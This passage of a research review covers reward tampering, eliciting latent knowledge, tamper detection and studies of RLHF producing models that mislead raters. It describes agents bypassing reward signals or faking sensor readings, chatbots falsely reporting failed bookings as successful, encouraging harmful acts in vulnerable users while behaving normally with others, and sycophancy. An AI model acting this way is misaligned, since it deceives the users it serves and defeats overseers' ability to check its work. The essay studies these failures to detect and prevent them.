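- E₁, …, Eₙ describe the environment, which the agent does not see directly. E₁ is the goal, and equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- S is the agent's main input, such as a camera image, and is a complicated function of the environment.
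- A is the agent's action, which helps determine the environment at the next moment.
- R is the reward, which depends on the environment and the action.

During early training, the engineers limit the agent's actions, for instance by keeping every number in A between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, the agent can change only some of the environment's variables. The others stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁. The engineers then widen the limits. The agent can now use some of the other variables to get reward without producing an apricot, which is easier than producing one.

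For example, let E₂ be the signal from a wire that bypasses the reward button. There is no wire during early training, so E₂ is 0. The rules "reward equals E₁" and "reward equals the larger of E₁ and E₂" therefore both fit all the data. An agent that has learned the second rule will install the wire once it can. Yudkowsky wants a method that produces an agent that instead uses its new freedom to get apricots onto plates more effectively.

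He rules out two easy ways to pass the test. Engineers could freeze the agent's learning, so he requires the agent to get better at producing apricots as its range of actions grows. They could also include a camera that nothing can fool, but the agent might then pursue the camera's image rather than the apricot. He therefore requires that, at some point in training, the agent be able to put a television screen in front of any sensor.

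Yudkowsky names two approaches. One, *causal identification*, treats the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's observations. Statisticians have methods for reasoning about hidden causes in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another. A solution would pick out E₁ uniquely while the agent is passive, and would produce an agent that keeps pursuing E₁ once it can interfere. In the wire example, rewards from early training cannot pick out E₁, so the method would need other information.

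The other approach is to train the agent to avoid tampering. Engineers repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time opening up an easier way to get reward without apricots. For the first few rounds, they use an extra signal, Q, to tell the agent when it has earned reward in a fake way. They then switch Q off and see whether the agent also avoids new fakes. For the test to be fair, the agent must eventually be able to interfere with Q as well.

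Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is closer to something engineers could try with existing tools, but suspects it may only teach an agent not to interfere with its own signals. He is more hopeful that an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal would keep putting apricots on plates if a stranger started pressing the reward button. In the most optimistic case, an agent trained to avoid tampering would learn to identify the apricot because that is the best way to pass the test.

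### Letting people judge hypotheses

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes another way to define a goal over a model of the world, using a bridge classifier that sorts the states of a learned model. The classifier can survive an *ontological crisis*, in which the system replaces its basic picture of the world, such as by switching from solid objects to atoms. The system then relearns the classifier from the original examples, described in the new terms.

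The labelling hypothesis still fits those examples at least as well, so Demski proposes that people instead rate the system's hypotheses about its goal. The system would try to predict those ratings when choosing between hypotheses.

Suppose the system has two candidate goals, "there is food in the room" and "someone recorded this scene as an example of food". Every labelled scene fits both, but a person reading both descriptions would immediately reject the second. Demski also suggests asking people to classify invented scenes, which is a less direct way to get the same judgement.

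Either version needs explanations that people can understand, and a trained network does not contain sentences like these. In the discussion below the essay, Demski considers dropping utility functions and asking instead what a person would want the system to do in each situation. This has the same difficulty, because the situation includes the system's internal state, which someone would have to explain to the person.

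The explanation could also be wrong. If engineers train the system to produce explanations that people approve of, it may learn to write "there is food in the room" as the explanation of a hypothesis that is only about the camera. People would then need some assurance that the explanation matches what the model represents.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get that assurance. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault with many sensors and moving parts. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage looks best.

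Some of those sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place. The predictor can then get the footage right only if its computation somehow reflects the tampering. In this sense, it has *latent knowledge* of something the footage does not show.

Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could reject any plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the trick worked. A reliable reporter would let engineers base a goal on the diamond itself rather than on the footage.

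The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, people can tell exactly what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. The engineers then hope that it will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow. At least two different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
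- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen that shows a picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Neither answer appears in the training data, because people labelled only scenes they understood. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and ask how to get the direct translator even when every training label is right.

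They look for a training method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it produces a bad reporter. They reject a method if they find one plausible failure, because they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that the method would usually fail.

### Two proposed fixes

One proposal takes the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then reports truthfully what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and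 loses reward.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It does as well in training as the direct translator. But it still fails when the AI exploits something no one would think of, such as an effect in the camera's transistors that depends on physics people don't understand.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but people might still know less than the predictor. The predictor gained its knowledge through training that adjusted its parameters to fit data, which may be much easier than gaining the same knowledge through explanations that people can follow. Even if people could adopt the predictor's model directly, it might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, and it would also be a problem for Demski's readable hypotheses.

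Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for all the computation its answer depends on, including the predictor's. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, whereas the direct translator can use earlier steps. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen tears in full view. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will reveal it. The penalty would therefore favour the translator.

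The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the thief will take it. The translator has to keep following the predictor's computation to find out. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

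The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict, since the direct translator can give different answers for two worlds with identical footage. But a reporter could earn that reward by giving partly random answers.

These exchanges don't prove that the problem is unsolvable. The penalty on computation fails only in certain cases, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly designed set of training questions could make honest answers require the least computation. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a solution for the worst case exists.

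### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an agent *honest* if it always gives the answer most probable under its own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator thinks most probable. A *robustly capable* agent acts optimally under every change of circumstances in a given set. They assume that training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.

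According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and is dishonest. This conclusion is stronger than comparing surprisal would justify, because a robustly capable agent by definition earns as much reward as possible, which here means reproducing the mistakes.

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. For example, an engineer might label a thousand simple programs correctly but miss a subtle fault in a harder one. An agent that predicts which programs are correct and an agent that predicts the engineer's labels would then do equally well in training. If the training method does not favour some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce the agent that predicts labels, called the evaluation simulator.

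The theorem shows that this may happen but gives no estimate of how often. It would still hold if networks had a strong tendency to learn the honest policy. It also does not cover methods that distinguish between agents by their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using research on the internal workings of networks to provide feedback, and call for experiments on how far honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

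They simplify the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Ontology mismatch might therefore make the problem harder in real systems. If nothing in an agent's model corresponds to a diamond, it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

### When several measurements can lie

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* turned the vault into a test for language models. In its simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program in which the "vault" is a list that contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some commands, and the program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, all three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone. The protector overwrites the functions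 that report the shine and the contents, and then the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock.

The detector learns from a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes don't and nobody says when. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake successes. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. (Researchers call this measure AUROC.)

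| Dataset | Fact of interest | Measurements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story meet its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
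| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Its test results | No technique got far beyond the baselines |

The best technique for the stories and texts is to look for traces of failed tampering. When some measurements indicate success and others don't, something like tampering has probably happened. The researchers train a *probe*, a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. The technique works if successful tampering leaves the same internal trace as failed tampering. The text and programming datasets are less realistic because failed tampering doesn't leave strong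 evidence in them.

In the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the model's internal activations contained the information. The problem was to find it without those answers. This supports the basic idea of eliciting latent knowledge, though the "truth" in the stories was GPT-4's opinion of what would happen. The researchers also wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, with no agent learning to get past the detector, so the scores do not show how well these techniques would work in training.

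### Looking for unusual computation

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes another approach to distinguishing cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases where it expects the diamond only to appear to stay. A detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on examples that people understand, and flags cases where the activity differs. This doesn't require translating the model's concepts, and the detector doesn't have to identify the trick, because people can investigate or discard whatever it flags.

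Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to answer in two ways. The models answered correctly when the prompt included a name from one group, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule when the name came from another, such as Bob. They gave the detectors labelled examples only of easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify the faulty mode on hard questions with new names.

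The best detector had an average score of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also had access to the unlabelled test questions in advance, which would be impossible if it had to catch the first bad action as it happened. Detectors without that access did somewhat worse. On Llama, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

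The test also showed that a detector can easily succeed for the wrong reason. An older version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could pass by checking whether the prompt mentioned Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in each group, detection became easier on only one task and much harder on many.

### Finding truth without labels

If people cannot label the hard cases, engineers can try to find the model's own concept of truth without labels. Internal coherence maximisation, for instance, searches for a set of true-or-false answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Such a method finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better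 than chance because nothing indicated this preference to the model.

Truth is presumably more prominent than a taste for sunny poems, but other concepts can be more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only on an easy task. Their easy-to-hard method trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to much harder material. This resembles the basic plan for training a reporter.

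One test used true and false public statements that leaned politically left or right. Although the prompt was a question about factual accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another test, the methods had to find the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and they performed worse when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions. This is close to the original worry, because a method that tracks a character's beliefs is partway to being a human simulator.

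The methods had trouble with two other conditions that are likely in practice. The label-free methods often did worse on imbalanced training sets than on balanced ones, and a training set for detecting malicious computer commands may contain almost no malicious examples. Many methods were also at least as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics, and one marked every liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes, or combining label-free training with easy labels, helped only in some cases.

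Canavan and colleagues did not test every method, and some of their datasets are artificial. More worryingly, they point out in a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

### Describing a better evaluator

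In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use a model's tendency to learn what its evaluator wants. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator who will judge the answer, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the engineers describe a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned to fit its answers to the description, it should give the answers this better evaluator would reward.

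In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and a reward of s for agreeing with one. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers set the stated suggestibility to zero, a value the model had never seen.

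| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The comparison with random descriptions shows that the improvement came from the content of the real descriptions, not from the extra text. But the improvement is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the description in six of them and stayed as sycophantic as before in the other three. The test was also fairly easy. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user already earned more than agreeing, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen in training.

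The second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. The scores came from another language model, which was closely related to the one that wrote the training articles.

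Both tasks were simple enough for people to check the answers. A much harder test would involve an evaluator who knows that the diamond is gone even though every camera shows it in place, because the model would have to draw on knowledge that no evaluator had rewarded it for using during training.

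## Does ordinary training produce agents that mislead their raters?

Researchers on both sides accept that training on human ratings gives an agent an incentive to mislead its raters, but they disagree about how often ordinary training produces agents that do so. Such behaviour may be rare because honest work is easier to learn than the tricks, or because raters catch most of the tricks an agent stumbles on. The software assistant that hides its errors is a constructed example and the robot hand is a single anecdote, so neither shows how common the behaviour is.

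### Judges with a time limit

The best-known measurement comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025). Most earlier experiments had deliberately planted misleading behaviour in models, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it appears unplanned. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. They never instructed the models to deceive or trained them on examples of deception.

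In the reading task, each question is about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and has two possible answers. The model, Llama-2-7B, picks an answer and writes an argument for it. In the programming task, another small model writes a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could compare people's approval with whether the answers and programs were correct.

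They tried two reward models for reading. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study. The other was a general preference model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question and pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate a rater. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. The rule's verdicts matched a person's almost as well as a second person's did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

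The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question with the text in front of them, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
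|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed, but false approvals rose by 24.1 points in reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise does not come from the model failing different questions. Judges did worse than chance when they evaluated the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

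The judges were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But these programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on their tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first one the judge wrote. In the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's invented evidence was more relevant and its arguments contained fewer contradictions.

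Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the imitated ratings, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

Finally, the researchers tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe of the model's internal activations. A similar probe scores 99.3% (where 50% is guessing) at detecting faulty code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when it sees a trigger. On the model from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers tuned it. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on deception that ordinary training produces. There may also have been less to detect, because a model can write a convincing wrong program without representing it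 as wrong.

### The missing stories

The main challenge to this study is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the study. When they reran the original code, they noticed that the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They looked for the reason and found two problems.

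The code cut each text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

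Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, and gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

| Set-up | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
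| Original | About 50% | Yes |
| Newer model and new instructions, text still missing or cut | Close to chance | No |
| Newer model and new instructions, full text | 72%, up from 49% | No |

In the last row, RLHF made the model much better at the task, which reverses the original result. In the middle row, the harmful pattern in simulation had already disappeared before Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, although they write in their summary that the missing text entirely explains the pattern. The older model or the original instructions must have contributed too, and the experiment does not show which. Restoring the text does explain most of the gain in accuracy.

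The re-examination also looked for a different harmful pattern from the one in the original study. It checked whether reward rose while accuracy fell, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model that argues better without becoming more accurate would pass the newer test and could still mislead people. Even the model with 72% accuracy gives some wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not ask people whether those answers had become more convincing.

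The total harm depends on how often the model is wrong as well as how often judges approve its wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong before training and judges approve 46.7% of those, as in the original study. About 23% of all answers are then wrong but approved. If training raises false approvals to 70.2% and leaves accuracy unchanged, that share grows to 35%. If training also raises accuracy to 72%, the share falls to about 20%, although each remaining mistake is harder to catch.

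Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though that model also never saw the text. They had a small computing budget, and one run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They did not retrain the programming model either, but they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so their criticism weakens that result less than the reading results. However, the reward for programming came from two simple tests, so the result depends on how well those tests stand in for a human rater.

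### Flawed supervision or a flawed experiment

When the criticism first appeared online in December 2025, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the supervision flawed. They said they had built a reward with realistic weaknesses, but had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long document. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, although the largest companies probably have the resources to avoid this. They stood by their description of the behaviour as unintended, but accepted that intent is a matter of degree.

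The argument about time is reasonable, since a text of 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace and the judges had three minutes. Many real raters probably do approve answers about documents they have not read. But this does not justify cutting the text that the policy sees, because a company has no reason to train a model on questions the model cannot answer. The problem is also hard to notice in the original paper, because the appendix that leaves the text out of the reward model's inputs also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, so the omission looks like shorthand.

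The reply therefore rebuts the charge that the researchers built the deception in, but the set-up is still not standard. The study is good evidence that training against a judge who cannot check facts can produce arguments that fool people, including people who have the facts in front of them. It does not reliably estimate how often this happens when the model and the judge both have the information they need.

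### Agreeing with mistaken users

Other experiments that don't depend on the disputed code also suggest that ordinary training can produce agents that mislead their raters. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant misled real shoppers after training on immediate ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with statements that are literally true). However, these results count misleading language, and a vague answer can still be correct.

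Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the mistake. Let the *gap* be the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the answers that correct it. If β is a small number that measures how strongly training pushes towards high reward, then

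change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × gap.

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 2, a model that agrees 20% of the time before training becomes about 3 percentage points more likely to agree, while one that agrees 1% of the time becomes only 0.2 points more likely. Training therefore increases agreement very little at first if the model already answers confidently and correctly. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average.

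Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. A model that had gone through full RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

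These results suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. The same reward model can push a policy towards honesty on most questions and towards flattery on a large minority. The theory also explains why raters who mildly prefer agreement do not always produce a reward model that rewards it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. Reward models use the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the one firm rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so the model gives correction a slightly higher reward. Raters' strong dislike of mistakes can therefore protect against flattery, but only when they notice the mistakes.

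### The two per cent who could be manipulated

The strongest experimental results concern ratings from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) used language models to play users who gave a chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Micah Carroll, one of its two lead authors, also co-wrote the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' study, so at least one critic of that study takes the danger seriously.

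The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and ratings from the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it to produce more of what got a thumbs-up. In one task, a user asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This behaviour resembles that of the software assistant that hides its error messages, but it came from actually training a language model.

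In a task resembling therapy, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. It hid nothing from these users, who knew exactly what it had said. Their ratings were misleading because the users rewarded immediate approval and ignored the harm that would follow.

Few real users would respond this way, so the researchers also tested a mixed population. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, while a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with background on the user, which described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else normal advice. An agent that can tell the two groups apart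 earns the most reward this way. The effect persisted when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot from the 2% experiment scored the same as the original model. Adding general safety data during training improved the scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. (Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some tasks, but it also led the booking assistant to adopt subtler tricks.)

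Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers chose tasks where they expected it, and they wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it. They acknowledge that the experiment had no real users and that one task was unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group. They don't show how many real users belong to such a group or how reliably a chatbot could recognise them.

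### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

A milder form of the problem appeared in a real product a few months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

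The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied largely on the same kind of judgement that the update had trained the model to score well on, and good results could not show whether the model served users better or only pleased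 them more.

The ChatGPT case is the best evidence that the problem can occur in practice, since ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a figure for how often the model flattered people. Flattery does not always mislead, because a user can enjoy a compliment without believing it. It does count as misleading the labeller when, for example, praise for a bad plan earns a thumbs-up.

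### Paid annotators and end users

Much of the disagreement depends on who supplies the labels. Chandna and colleagues accept that products trained on user feedback have already misled users. Their doubts are about standard RLHF with paid annotators, who differ from users in several ways.

| | Paid annotators | End users |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows about the rater | Usually nothing | The conversation, and sometimes memories of earlier ones |
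| When they give a rating | On every assigned example | Only when they choose to |
| Interest in the answer | Usually none | Often a personal one |
| Knowledge of the consequences | Rarely any | Often some, but usually after the rating |

The agent's knowledge of the rater may matter most. Suppose a trick gains 1 point with 2% of raters and loses 1 point with everyone else. An agent that cannot tell raters apart loses an average of 0.96 points by using it, so training discourages the trick. An agent that can recognise the 2%, and uses the trick only on them, gains an average of 0.02 points, so training favours it. Williams and colleagues regard annotators as harder to exploit than users because training on annotators' ratings rewards only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who chats with the model personally, since the model can then learn something about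 them from the conversation.

Personal interest may make the difference larger. People who ask a question based on a false belief are likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers than if someone independent does. They have not tested this, but a test would only require a second group to rate the same answers.

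*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports more ordinary biases in user ratings at Meta, which trained 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict their ratings gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the same model gave higher scores to flattery. Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward, and used user reactions to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

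*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that, in a live product, training a chatbot on predicted "Love" reactions raised the actual rate of those reactions by up to 28%. In the most aggressive version, a stylised "Bye!" appeared in 2.8% of the chatbot's turns, compared with 0.7% before. This shows that a model can learn to produce something that merely accompanies good ratings, although an early goodbye doesn't mislead anyone about a fact.

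Using annotators does not remove the risk. The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model for user conversations, but real users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. This was the same kind of failure as the endless volleys in Pong, and the company discovered it because the improvement did not appear in real users' engagement.

The distinction between paid annotators and users is also less clear in the evidence than in the argument. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task was trained on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where unpaid visitors rate answers to their own questions. These visitors are anonymous, so a model cannot target them individually, but they have the same personal interest in the answers as other users. The study is therefore not a clean test of paid annotators, even apart from the missing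 text.

Users often learn the outcome later, an advantage that these training methods mostly waste. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would use some of that knowledge.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would repeat Wen and colleagues' human study without the faults in its training. It would use a current model and ordinary annotator ratings, and give both the policy and the reward model all the material the task requires. New judges would then assess answers from before and after training. The main measure would be how often they approve wrong answers, counting only questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, as in the original study. The experiment would also report overall accuracy.

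The experiment would also need a comparison model trained on true correctness, because behaviour can change during training without any reward for the change. For example, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the chatbot's answers before the reward model scored them, but its use of emojis still more than doubled over 120 training steps, apparently because it copied the style of earlier messages. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise many studies of deception and sycophancy more broadly for having too few interventions that test causes. Lukas Fluri co-wrote both that paper and the re-examination.

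The human labelling would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 45% to 55%, the study would need about 390 wrong answers from each version, if the verdicts are independent. Adding an equal number of right answers brings the total to 1,560 verdicts, which would take 78 hours at three minutes each, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' study. Several training runs would cost more, but they are necessary because the result of a single run can be due to chance.

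If false approvals rose clearly more than in the comparison model, across several tasks and runs, that would show that ordinary training on raters' labels produces misleading agents even when the information needed to do better is available. If accuracy rose and false approvals did not, the original reading result would seem to be due to its missing texts. The outcome might also depend on how long the raters have. If false approvals rose when raters had three minutes but not when they had thirty, that would mean ordinary training produces agents that exploit raters' lack of time, and a company could reduce the problem by paying raters to take longer.

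For user feedback, a company could run the test on tasks whose outcomes it can check later, such as bookings and refunds. It would train one version with users' ratings and one without, then count how often each reports success when the task has failed. It would also have to report the results separately for different kinds of users, because a chatbot that misleads only 2% of users would barely change the overall average.

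## Do detectors stop the behaviour or teach evasion?

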